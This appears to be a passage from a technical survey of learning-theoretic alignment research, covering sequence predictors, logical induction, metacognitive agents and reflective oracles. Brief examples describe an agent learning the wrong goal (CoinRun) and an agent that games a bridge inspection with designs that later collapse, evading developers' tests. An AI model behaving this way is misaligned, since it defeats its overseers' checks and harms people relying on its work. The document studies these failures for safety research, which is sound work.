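The most concrete results so far concern a much simpler problem, in which a learner sees a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. The learner takes no actions, and the sequence has no randomness. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, looked for predictors that are efficient, have provable limits on their mistakes, and eventually predict rich families of sequences almost perfectly. Earlier methods usually had only two of these properties. Solomonoff's predictor, for example, lacks only efficiency.

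The approach replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures that a computer can work with. One of them uses straight-line programs, which are lists of rules that each build a string by joining letters and other strings. For example, three rules produce abcabdabcabd:

A = ab

B = AcAd

S = BB

The size of a program is the total length of its rules' right-hand sides, here 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. The straight-line complexity of a string is the size of the smallest program that produces it. Adding a rule that joins two copies of the last string doubles the string's length but adds only 2 to the program's size, so 20 more such rules give a program of size 48 that produces a string of 12.6 million letters.

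Kosoy's predictor for this measure, Lempel-Ziv Plurality, uses LZ77, a compression method from 1977 that ZIP files still use. LZ77 cuts a string into factors, each of which is either a new letter or the longest possible copy of something earlier. The example becomes

a | b | c | ab | d | abcabd

While reading the last factor, the predictor asks where it could have been copied from.

Suppose the factor so far reads ab. The string ab has occurred twice before, followed first by c and then by d. Each occurrence counts as one vote for the letter that followed it, and the predictor chooses the letter with the most votes, but here c and d tie. The next letter is c, so only the first occurrence still counts, and it predicts the rest correctly. The predictor makes at most seven mistakes, all in the first nine letters, and makes no more if the pattern keeps repeating.

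The general bound follows from counting votes. Whenever the predictor is wrong within a factor, at least half of the votes were wrong, and those occurrences lose their vote. A string of length n offers fewer than n occurrences, so this can happen at most log₂ n times per factor. Adding one possible mistake on the first letter of each factor gives

mistakes ≤ m × (1 + log₂ n)

where m is the number of factors, which is never more than the straight-line complexity.

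The Fibonacci word is a harder test because it never settles into a repeating cycle. It starts with 0 and 01, and each later stage joins the previous two, which gives 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. A program of size 58 produces its first 1,346,269 symbols, so the predictor makes at most about 1,240 mistakes on them, fewer than one in a thousand. The predictor stores only the list of factors and counts votes without decompressing them.

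Kosoy also proved a condition for a complexity measure to allow so few mistakes, ignoring computing time. The logarithm of the number of strings with complexity at most m must be at most about m, up to logarithmic factors. Kolmogorov complexity meets this condition because fewer than 2^(m+1) programs have at most m bits.

### What the second and third papers add

The first paper also covers automatic sequences, in which a finite automaton reads the digits of a position and outputs the symbol at that position. If positions are numbered from 0, the Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001..., has a 1 at each position whose binary form contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton with two states can compute it, since it only has to track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s.

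An automaton that reads the leading digit first divides the sequence into consecutive blocks, which suits straight-line programs, while one that reads the last digit first divides it into interleaved strands, such as the even and odd positions. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a predictor for the second case and then a more general measure, arithmetic repetition complexity. This is the smallest number of equations that determine a string, where each equation either specifies one symbol or sets two evenly spaced subsequences equal.

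Suppose two sensors take turns reporting, and their readings repeat after 101 and 103 reports. The combined stream repeats only after 20,806 symbols, but 206 equations can describe it. Of these, 204 give the two sensors' first cycles, and two make each sensor's readings repeat. Kosoy's predictor for this measure runs in polynomial time and makes on the order of m log n mistakes, where m is the number of equations and n is the number of symbols. Ignoring constants, that is about 4,100 mistakes in a million symbols here. However, Kosoy found no useful bound on the predictor's memory.

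*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) recovers a memory bound by restricting the descriptions to layered zipline programs. A zipline program resembles a straight-line program, but its rules interleave strings instead of joining them end to end, so that aaa and bcd give abacad. In a layered zipline program, all the rules in a layer interleave the same number of strings. That number must come from a fixed list. With the list {2, 3}, a single predictor covers automata in base 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and every other product of twos and threes.

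| Complexity m | Paper | Mistakes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton states, leading digit first | I | m log m (log n)² | m log m log n |
| Straight-line program size | I | m log n | m log n |
| Automaton states, last digit first | II | m log m log n | m (log m log n + (log n)²) |
| Arithmetic repetition | II | m log n | no useful bound |
| Layered zipline width, list of r numbers | III | m log m (log n)² | m (log m + log n)(log n)^r |

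The table leaves out constants and treats the base, the alphabet and the list as fixed. In the last row, the exponent r makes the memory bound large for long lists. For a million symbols, the list {2} contributes a factor of about 22 to the bound, and {2, 3, 5} contributes a factor of about 12,600. It is an open question whether a predictor could cover everything in the fourth row with little memory.

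None of these predictors handles noise well. Suppose a repeating binary pattern has 5% of its symbols flipped at random. A predictor that always predicted the original pattern would be wrong 5% of the time, but for long sequences the LZ77 bound allows mistakes on roughly 29% of symbols, and for fair coin flips it gives no guarantee. The predictors also do not choose actions, so they address only part of the fourth requirement and none of the third.

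### Learning rules that leave something open

Real sequences often have rules that restrict the next symbol without determining it. A car's design limits how fast it can accelerate, for example, but not when the driver will press the pedal. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies learners for such rules. In each round the learner sees a situation x and names a set of possible outcomes. The true hypothesis h also gives a set h(x), and the actual outcome y always lies in it. The learner is right if

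y ∈ prediction ⊆ h(x)

A prediction is correct only if it includes what happened and excludes everything the true rule forbids. A learner that always answers "anything could happen" therefore makes many mistakes.

In ordinary online learning, where each situation has one correct label, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or can reach N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning adds exactly one more possibility, in which this number grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors.

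To see where √N comes from, suppose that one of infinitely many valves is stuck open, while the others may be open or closed at each inspection. In each round the learner must say which positions are possible for a given valve, and then it sees the valve's actual position. If it answers "open or closed" for the stuck valve, it is wrong, but seeing the valve open doesn't reveal the mistake. If it answers "open" for a working valve, it is also wrong, but if it then sees the valve closed, it learns that this valve works.

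A good strategy is to answer "open or closed" until a valve has been open in √N inspections and never closed, and "open" after that. The learner makes at most √N mistakes on the stuck valve. Each mistake on a working valve requires √N earlier inspections of that valve, so the learner makes at most √N mistakes on working valves too. Over a million rounds, the total is at most 2,000.

Ambiguous hypotheses are also harder to learn when there are only finitely many. A learner with 1,000 ordinary hypotheses can avoid making more than 9 mistakes, because each mistake can rule out half of those that remain, but with 1,000 ambiguous ones it may make as many as 999. Kosoy's optimal algorithm is not meant to be efficient. The theory also assumes that the true rule is among the hypotheses, and Kosoy reports that the classical methods for dropping this assumption do not seem to work here.

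### Does deep learning already have such a prior?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as the transformers behind today's language models, already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. These algorithms run on real hardware and learn to predict text, code and much else. If they do have such a prior, researchers could study these networks instead of inventing a new language.

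The theory that would confirm this is still at an early stage. Infinitely many functions fit any training set but differ on other inputs, and a network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies towards some functions over others, determine which one it learns. UK AISI notes that these biases depend on the architecture, the training algorithm, the data and other factors. Even networks with identical architectures can learn different functions, with some memorising their data and others finding the general rule.

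Some known failures also fit poorly with a simple form of Occam's razor. In the reversal curse, a language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". A learner that preferred short descriptions of the world should store such a fact once and use it in both directions. UK AISI describes most current explanations of such failures as after-the-fact stories rather than theories that could have predicted the failures.

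Researchers are developing more precise tools. Singular learning theory measures the effective complexity of a trained network, roughly by how freely its parameters can vary without increasing its errors. UK AISI lists as an open question whether such measures can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino et al., 2025) defines a representation as compositional if it is expressive and also a simple function of its parts. The paper bases this definition on algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity, and tests it on real and synthetic data. Researchers could test the link with Kosoy's work directly by checking whether networks make more mistakes on sequences with higher straight-line complexity.

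Kosoy does not put this route first, because mainstream academics already work on it and a major breakthrough could make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to align them. Kosoy still considers it reasonable for well-placed alignment researchers to do this work, provided they have the judgement to withhold dangerous results. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that Kosoy's own programme may carry the same risk, because an efficient learner with a frugal universal prior would itself be a powerful AI technique.

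### What developers could predict with a known prior

In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers had to move the coin to find out what the agent had learned. With an explicit prior, they could have compared the weights of "reach the coin" and "run to the right" beforehand. If "run to the right" had the shorter description, they would have known to add levels with the coin elsewhere.

A mistake bound would also help developers estimate how much data a system needs to learn what people value. Suppose a person's verdicts on a long series of cases formed a sequence with a straight-line complexity of 1,000. Kosoy's predictor would then need at most about 21,000 corrections over the first million cases. Nobody knows whether human values have such a short description in any of these languages, and real verdicts are noisy. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, so one of the 21,000 could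 still be irreversible.

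## Uncertainty about the results of computations

A Bayesian agent is uncertain about the world, but the theory assumes that it knows everything that follows from each of its hypotheses. Real agents often know exactly how something works without knowing what it will do. A chess player can know all the rules and still not know whether White can force a win.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but has not computed. The usual example is the millionth decimal digit of π. The definition of π determines this digit, and a laptop can compute it in about a second. Until someone runs the program, it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

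### Why probability theory cannot express it

The laws of probability rule out uncertainty about the result of a computation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that the millionth decimal digit of pi is 1, so every true statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit.

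Bayes' rule describes how to learn from observations, so it does not help with uncertainty that a reasoner can resolve by thinking. For example, a reasoner can work out which digit of π a computer will print without seeing the output, but it could not do this if a coin toss decided the output. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Some later proposals let a reasoner consider B less probable than A until it has proved that A implies B, but they do not specify which probabilities it should use before then.

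A common defence of the laws of probability is that people who break them will accept bets they are sure to lose. Someone who sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the millionth digit is 1 will certainly lose 90 cents. But the buyer can be sure of this profit only after computing the digit, which nobody could do if the bet were about digit number 10^100.

### A market in mathematical statements

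*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned this observation into a standard of rationality for reasoners with limited computing power. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day, a slow but reliable process publishes new theorems.

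The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices. On day n, a trader can run for time polynomial in n. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without bound while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant's team proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. On day n, it works as follows:

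1. Take the first n traders from a list of all the allowed ones.
2. Enter each trader once with every whole-dollar budget, and shrink any order that could lose more than the budget.
3. Add up all the orders, multiplying those of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b).
4. Search for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the statements turn out.

Suppose there are only two traders, with equal weight, and each day's statement is that some remote digit of π is a 7. At a price of p dollars, the first trader orders 0.1 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. The second wrongly assumes that half the digits are 7s, and orders 0.5 − p. The two orders cancel at a price of 30 cents, where the second trader buys 0.2 shares a day. Those shares are worth 10 cents each on average, so it loses an average of 4 cents a day. If each bet is settled before the next,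 a budget of $1 lasts about 25 days, after which the price is 10 cents.

Suitable prices always exist because traders must change their orders continuously as prices change. At some set of prices, the combined order is zero for every statement, except that it may buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

Nobody can exploit these prices, because the combined order gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1 in total, and the budgets limit its losses to $2. If one trader's scaled winnings exceeded $3, the other traders would have to lose more than $2, which their budgets prevent. A trader that never risks more than b dollars can therefore win at most about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is finite.

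### What follows from the criterion

Suppose a fast program prints one provable statement a day, such as "program P never outputs a number above 9 on input n", and each proof takes years to find. If the prices of these statements kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents of profit, and repeat forever. The prices must therefore approach $1 long before the proofs arrive.

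When traders can't find a pattern in a sequence of statements, the prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, if no trader can predict remote digits of π, such as digit number 2^n on day n, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The digits have to be remote because a trader has enough time on day n to compute digit number n.

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties from the same criterion. The price of every statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the theorems never prove or disprove a statement, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor can also handle statements about itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly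 above, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 50 cents.

### No useful rates, enormous cost and no account of action

These guarantees concern the long run and give almost no information about any particular day. The bound above allows trader number 50 to win about 3.5 × 10^18 dollars while risking only $10. If we replace a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor.

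The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. It finds prices by brute-force search, and 100 statements priced to the nearest cent allow more than 10^200 combinations. It must also eventually run every allowed trader, since any one of them might find a way to profit. Garrabrant's team call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The third limit is that a logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose what to do, or even what to think about. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected reward given each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It can take either $5 or $10, and a wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 would earn nothing, so the agent takes the $5. The bet only applied if the agent took the $10, so it is called off, and the trader keeps its money and can make the same bet next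 time. Garrabrant's "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" (2017), listed in LessWrong's *Logical Induction* index, is about this type of failure. The agent could settle such bets by occasionally acting at random, but random actions are dangerous when there are traps.

jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that the difficulty is more than technical. If the agent is a program that in fact returns "$5", the statement that it returns "$10" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. On this view there is no correct answer to what would happen if a computation had a different output. Decision theories that need such an answer are then ill-defined.

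### From prices to decisions

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for robust decision making uses a simulated prediction market to form beliefs, much as a logical inductor does. It shows that market-like beliefs can guide action, at least in a simpler setting. The algorithm uses ideas from infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, which both came out of work on logical uncertainty.

The combination has an explicit regret bound, which logical induction lacks. But its bettors represent only a given class of hypotheses about the world, whereas a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader. The algorithm also does not decide which programs to run. Appel and Kosoy think a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty needs a model of agents that reason about their own computations.

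In "Two Paths from Logical Induction" (LessWrong, September 2026), Ashe Vazquez Nuñez tries to derive an account of action from logical induction. If some of a predictor's beliefs control a motor, the predictor will learn that those beliefs come true whenever it holds them. Vazquez Nuñez suggests defining actions as beliefs of this kind, and goals as likely outcomes that depend on them. One difficulty is that the definition also covers things nobody would call actions. Another is that the predictor's beliefs settle over time, so it becomes certain of what it will do and seems to have no choice left.

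The essay's second proposal is to treat the order of the traders as a source of preferences. An agent that keeps taking $5 would then prefer $5. This makes the behaviour consistent, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted the agent to take the $10. Both proposals are research plans without theorems so far. Vazquez Nuñez also suggests protecting the market only against simple traders, which might reduce the computation needed to approximate it.

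### Agents that can run programs

Kosoy's metacognitive agents treat thinking as a type of action. The agent consists of a learning algorithm, called the core, and a computer, called the envelope. The core acts on the outside world and observes it through one channel, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses a second channel to run programs on the envelope and read their outputs.

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a credal set over combinations of program outputs and events in the world, so it can link the two. For example, under one hypothesis, a bridge will hold if and only if program S outputs 1 for its design. The agent can consider a world in which S outputs 1 for design 17 and another in which it doesn't. Only one of these worlds is logically possible, but the agent may not find out which until it runs S.

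Regret has to be measured against some standard. Suppose an agent must build one of 1,000 designs, exactly one of which will hold, and has time to run S on 200 of them. If it ignored the computer, it could only pick at random, which succeeds 0.1% of the time. An agent that knew the output of every program would always succeed, but using that agent as the standard would lead back to uncomputable ideals like AIXI. The best policy that uses the computer checks 200 designs in random order and guesses among the rest if none passes, which succeeds 20.1% of the time. Metacognitive regret compares the learner with this last kind of policy. The standard is high enough to reward useful thinking, and an agent with limited time might be able to meet it.

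### Simulating traps before meeting them

Kosoy has sketched how such an agent could deal with traps, which make exact Bayes-optimal planning intractable. The agent has a prior over environments and a program that can quickly compute what this prior predicts after any history. It runs the program on many imaginary histories and looks for a simpler description of the results, such as a small automaton that marks some actions as safe. A second algorithm then uses this description to learn and plan in the real world.

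A cleaning robot could simulate falls down thousands of staircases without damaging itself. It might discover that, according to its prior, moving forward never causes lasting harm if the floor sensor reads less than two centimetres. Planning with this rule is much easier than considering every possible house, although the robot may miss some good routes.

The guarantee is intended to hold only when the agent's current beliefs allow a useful simplification, which the agent should then find and exploit. Simulation also cannot correct errors in the prior. If every hypothesis treats the workshop solvent as harmless, the robot's simulations will show no fires, so they will not stop it from burning the building down.

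### Learning about programs by asking questions

An agent cannot run every program, so it needs to generalise from the ones it has run. Query learning, which studies learners that choose their own questions, has a well-understood model of this in which the hypotheses are finite automata.

Programs and formulas have the structure of trees. In (3 + 4) × 7, the multiplication is at the top, with 3 + 4 and 7 below it. A tree automaton reads the tree from the bottom up and assigns each part one of finitely many states. With ten states, one for each possible last digit, it can find the last digit of a product of a million single-digit numbers without computing the product, which may be almost a million digits long.

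A learner discovers this automaton by running small expressions and grouping those that behave alike. For example, it provisionally gives 3 + 4 and 7 the same state, because both end in 7 and adding 5 to either gives a number ending in 2. The learner keeps its automaton until some expression's output differs from the automaton's output, and this counterexample reveals a new state.

In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that a method like this can find, in polynomial time, any automaton that reads strings, and others later extended the result to automata that read trees. The learner needs both to choose its inputs and to get counterexamples to its guesses. Learning without choosing inputs is as hard as breaking standard ciphers. A learner that chooses inputs but gets no counterexamples may need a trillion tries to find an automaton that accepts only one 40-bit password. A metacognitive agent can choose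 which programs to run, and it gets a counterexample whenever a program's result surprises it.

Angluin's theorem assumes that some automaton describes the outputs exactly. This assumption is false for programs in general, since no algorithm can decide which programs eventually stop. Kosoy therefore wants hypotheses that describe some regularities and leave other outputs unspecified, as in infra-Bayesianism.

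Kosoy also conjectures that an agent of this kind would never run out of mathematics to learn. For every true hypothesis, there should be a more precise true one that the agent could not reach just by learning a finite list of program outputs. This condition excludes trivial progress, such as learning that 2 + 2 = 4, which settles infinitely many programs that begin by checking this fact. Kosoy thinks the conjecture is very probably true but has not proved it.

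### Predicting an agent that improves its own reasoning

Kosoy lists metacognitive agents among the programme's main current topics, and expects them to lead to a mathematical account of recursive self-improvement. Some hypotheses come with a recommended prior for later learning. Under Kosoy's proposed definition, an agent improves itself if, when such a hypothesis is true, it learns the hypothesis and then learns roughly as well as the recommended prior allows. The agent's own hypotheses must also include the claim that this prior is a good one, and that claim must not be much more complex than the original hypothesis. Kosoy presented the idea in a 2023 talk and wrote it down later. Like the treatment of traps, the definition still lacks an algorithm with a proven regret bound.

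*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that any gap of this kind is a safety problem. If an AI lacks some important aspect of agency, it is probably too weak to protect people from other AIs. If it has that aspect and nobody understands how, it is probably misaligned, because few possible AIs are aligned. The argument includes no estimate of how much better reasoning would change an agent's behaviour.

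The change can be large even if the agent's goal and data stay the same. Suppose an agent earns its reward when a bridge passes inspection, and simulates designs to find the cheapest one that will pass. Among a million designs, ten are very cheap, pass inspection and later collapse. An agent that simulates 200 random designs has a 0.2% chance of finding one of the ten, so a developer who tests it 100 times will probably see no bad bridge. If the agent simulates 100,000 designs, the chance is 65%. An agent that learns which designs are worth simulating could have the same 65% chance with only 200 simulations, so capping its computing time would not keep the developer's tests valid.

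## Agents that predict themselves and each other

People and other AI systems may be learning about an agent while it learns about them, which makes them harder to predict than a bridge. The agent can simulate a bridge because the bridge does not react to what the agent expects.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails every round. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Alice assumes that Bob is flipping a coin with an unknown bias, and Bob assumes the same about Alice. Alice's best strategy is then to play the side Bob has played more often, and Bob's is to play the opposite of the side Alice has played more often. Neither strategy is equivalent to flipping a biased coin, so each player's strategy lies outside the other's hypothesis class.

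If both play heads when the counts are tied, they play one pair of choices for one round, another pair for two rounds, another for three, and so on. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, Bob has switched between heads and tails only 50 times. Anyone who expected him to repeat his last choice would almost always have been right. But Alice believes he chooses almost as if by flipping a fair coin, and she has won only 2,500 rounds.

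Alice could add Bob's strategy to her hypotheses and learn to beat him. Her strategy would then change, so Bob would have to add her new strategy to his hypotheses, which would change his strategy in turn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the core of the difficulty. Escaping the loop requires a class of hypotheses that contains the best strategies of the learners who use it.

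In a repeated game, a player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies the other players actually use. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that if every player's prior meets this condition, Bayesian players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which the grain-of-truth condition holds.

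It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best replies to their own members. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One small class contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. If Alice is fairly sure that Bob will start defecting in round 50, her best reply may be to start in round 49, which is also a strategy in the class. But the class leaves out any opponent who would cooperate again after a defection.

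### Simulation and self-reference

Instead of forming hypotheses about Bob, Alice might run his program to see what he will do. If Bob does the same, Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, and so on, and neither program ever finishes. Limiting the depth of simulation does not solve this, because a player who stops after ten levels correctly predicts only an opponent who stops after nine.

An agent can run into similar trouble when it reasons about its own action. The agent that used a logical inductor and kept taking $5 instead of $10 faced one version of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in "Embedded Agency". In another version, the agent knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs of what it would get for each action. If it finds a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10, it takes the $5. The proof contains no error,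 because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

Such a proof can exist. The agent can work out that if it found the proof, it would take the $5, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem turns this circular argument into a valid proof. The claim about the $10 is a spurious counterfactual, a statement about an action that is true only because the agent does not take that action.

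### Oracles that answer at random

Reflective oracles solve the problem of mutual prediction in an idealised setting. An oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above some number p. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

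The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

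Alice can now predict Bob without running his program. Each question to the oracle halves the range in which his probability of playing heads can lie, so ten questions narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. She can also use the oracle to choose between actions. If two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.5 to her, she writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.7 − 0.5)/2, or 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5. The answer is yes, so she takes the better action. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle may give either answer, which determines her action. When both players choose this way in a single round of matching pennies, the only consistent answers make each of them play heads half the time.

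*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles to define the class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can produce. It proves that such a program can also carry out the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over this class. Unlike AIXI's class, this one therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as the learner.

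This did not fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's original question, because the 2016 proof of convergence was for agents that use Thompson sampling, which explore more than Bayes-optimal agents do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing proof for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. It also gave more complete proofs for unknown games, where players who use Thompson sampling become increasingly likely to be playing almost the best reply to each other. These players don't need to know at the start that the others exist.

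All these strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The strategies are therefore closer to what real computers can do than they first seemed, but the result gives no usable algorithm.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once. His theorem doesn't apply to Wyeth's class because the class fails one of these conditions, purity. Purity requires that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the random one had a fair chance of making.

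Foster and Young had raised another obstacle. If tiny random amounts are added to the payoffs, a rational player is almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so almost never randomises. A player who can predict a deterministic opponent should exploit them, so the two cannot both predict each other and act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow arbitrary real-valued payoffs. They add that the oracle has some freedom in how it treats programs that never stop, which can make the two actions exactly equal in value.

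### The objection that everyone must share an oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and the theorems assume that all the agents use the same one. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each asks an oracle which side the other will take and then takes the same side. One oracle can consistently answer "left" about both drivers and another can answer "right", so the drivers crash if one uses the first oracle and the other uses the second.

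In this case the drivers could learn from experience, because "always keep right" is a simple program and every oracle's class contains it. But some reflective oracles contain information that no program could compute, and a strategy that uses one such oracle may not be in the class built on another.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the solution in effect requires someone to coordinate the design of all the agents. Wyeth and colleagues also find the assumption hard to justify for people. They consider it reasonable for an agent that predicts itself and suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture.

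### Agents that predict their own actions

Catt and colleagues introduced a self-predicting agent called Self-AIXI in 2023. AIXI searches through every possible future plan. Self-AIXI instead learns to predict its own behaviour from its past actions, and picks the action that looks best assuming it will then behave as predicted. As it improves, it learns to expect further improvement, so its choices can approach AIXI's without that search.

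For this to work, the agent's own policy has to be among the policies it considers. Catt et al. assumed this without constructing a class of policies for which it holds. Wyeth et al. constructed one using a reflective oracle. The argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI also requires a technical condition on how the agent behaves after actions it would not normally take. Nobody has shown that any class satisfies this condition.

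Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas the agent proposed by Meulemans and colleagues combines them. Each of that agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after each action and each observation, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

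This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Suppose an agent believes with probability s that its opponent is an exact copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise the opponent is a stranger who cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does. Suppose also that the agent's choice tells it nothing about which of these is true. With the payoffs above:

expected reward for cooperating = 2s + 2q(1 − s)

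expected reward for defecting = s + (1 + 2q)(1 − s)

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Under causal decision theory, the agent defects because its choice does not cause the copy's choice. If the opponent cooperates with fixed probability p, defecting earns 1 + 2p and cooperating earns 2p. Two copies that reason this way therefore both defect and get 1 each.

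The cooperation therefore comes from the choice of decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. They chose this theory partly because it makes the cooperation possible, and partly because today's large AI models also estimate conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions.

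They proved three main results:

1. Blackwell and Dubins's convergence theorem also covers the agent's predictions of its own actions, if its prior gives the true universe a grain of truth.
2. Agents that meet this condition approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.
3. A reflective universal inductor exists. This is a predictor whose hypotheses include universes where other agents use the same predictor, and it can supply the required grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes.

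The equilibrium in the second result need not be cooperative. If two copies start out believing they are strangers, both defect. They then see each other defect in every round, which is consistent both with being copies and with being strangers who always defect. Neither ever sees what would happen if it cooperated. The theory requires every action to have positive probability under the agent's beliefs, so that its expectations about each action are well defined. But the convergence theorem does not guarantee accurate expectations about actions the agent never takes, so an agent in the five-and-ten problem could still never take the $10.

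Occam's razor gives some support to an agent's belief that another agent is similar to it. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies takes only a few more bits, to specify that the program runs twice. Describing a universe that pairs the agent with one particular unrelated program of the same length takes about 1,000 more. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The agent could still misjudge the similarity, and it gets 0 if it mistakes a defector for its copy.

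The reflective universal inductor is an alternative to reflective oracles, but its guarantee of mutual prediction likewise applies to agents that use the same inductor. Proving that the inductor exists does not explain why independently designed agents would share it.

### Guarantees without a full model of the other agent

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave parts of an opponent's behaviour unspecified. This is enough for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player can treat the other as Murphy, the adversary in the theory. In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads with probability one half wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. If both agents can randomise and their hypothesis classes include the game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

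Planning for the worst case is less useful when both players could gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and cooperating guarantees only 0, so two agents that know nothing about each other both defect.

Exact copies can do better if they play repeatedly and either use no randomness or share the same random numbers. Each learns that the other always makes the same move as it does. When their moves match, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so even a simple learning algorithm should end up cooperating.

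Copies may also have different roles. Suppose a random draw makes one copy a giver and the other a receiver for the whole game, and in each round the giver can give up 1 so that the receiver gains 3. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as an environment that depends on the agent's policy, like Newcomb's problem. Murphy has to predict what the agent would do in both roles before the draw. If the agent assigns each role a weight of 0.5, a policy of giving is worth −0.5 + 1.5, or 1 per round. If it assigns a weight of 0.8 to being the giver, the same policy is worth −0.8 + 0.6, or −0.2 per round, so it doesn't give.

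Experience cannot correct these weights, because each copy sees only one role. Kosoy suggests that the prior therefore acts as a notion of fairness. Hypotheses of this kind also pose a computational problem, because each has to store Murphy's prediction of the agent's entire policy, so finite-state models cannot express them. Finding a natural class that contains such hypotheses and has an efficient learner is an open problem, as is the extension to similar agents with different goals or priors.

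### Haggling between unlike agents

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a 2024 post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, considers agents with different priors. The aim is a Pareto-efficient outcome, which means that no player could do better without another doing worse. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about which moves the others might make, and proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
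2. Among those that promise the highest reward, draw one according to the prior.
3. Follow the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it, then start again.

The post proves that if any hypothesis on the list is true, a sufficiently patient agent earns almost as much as that hypothesis guarantees, or more.

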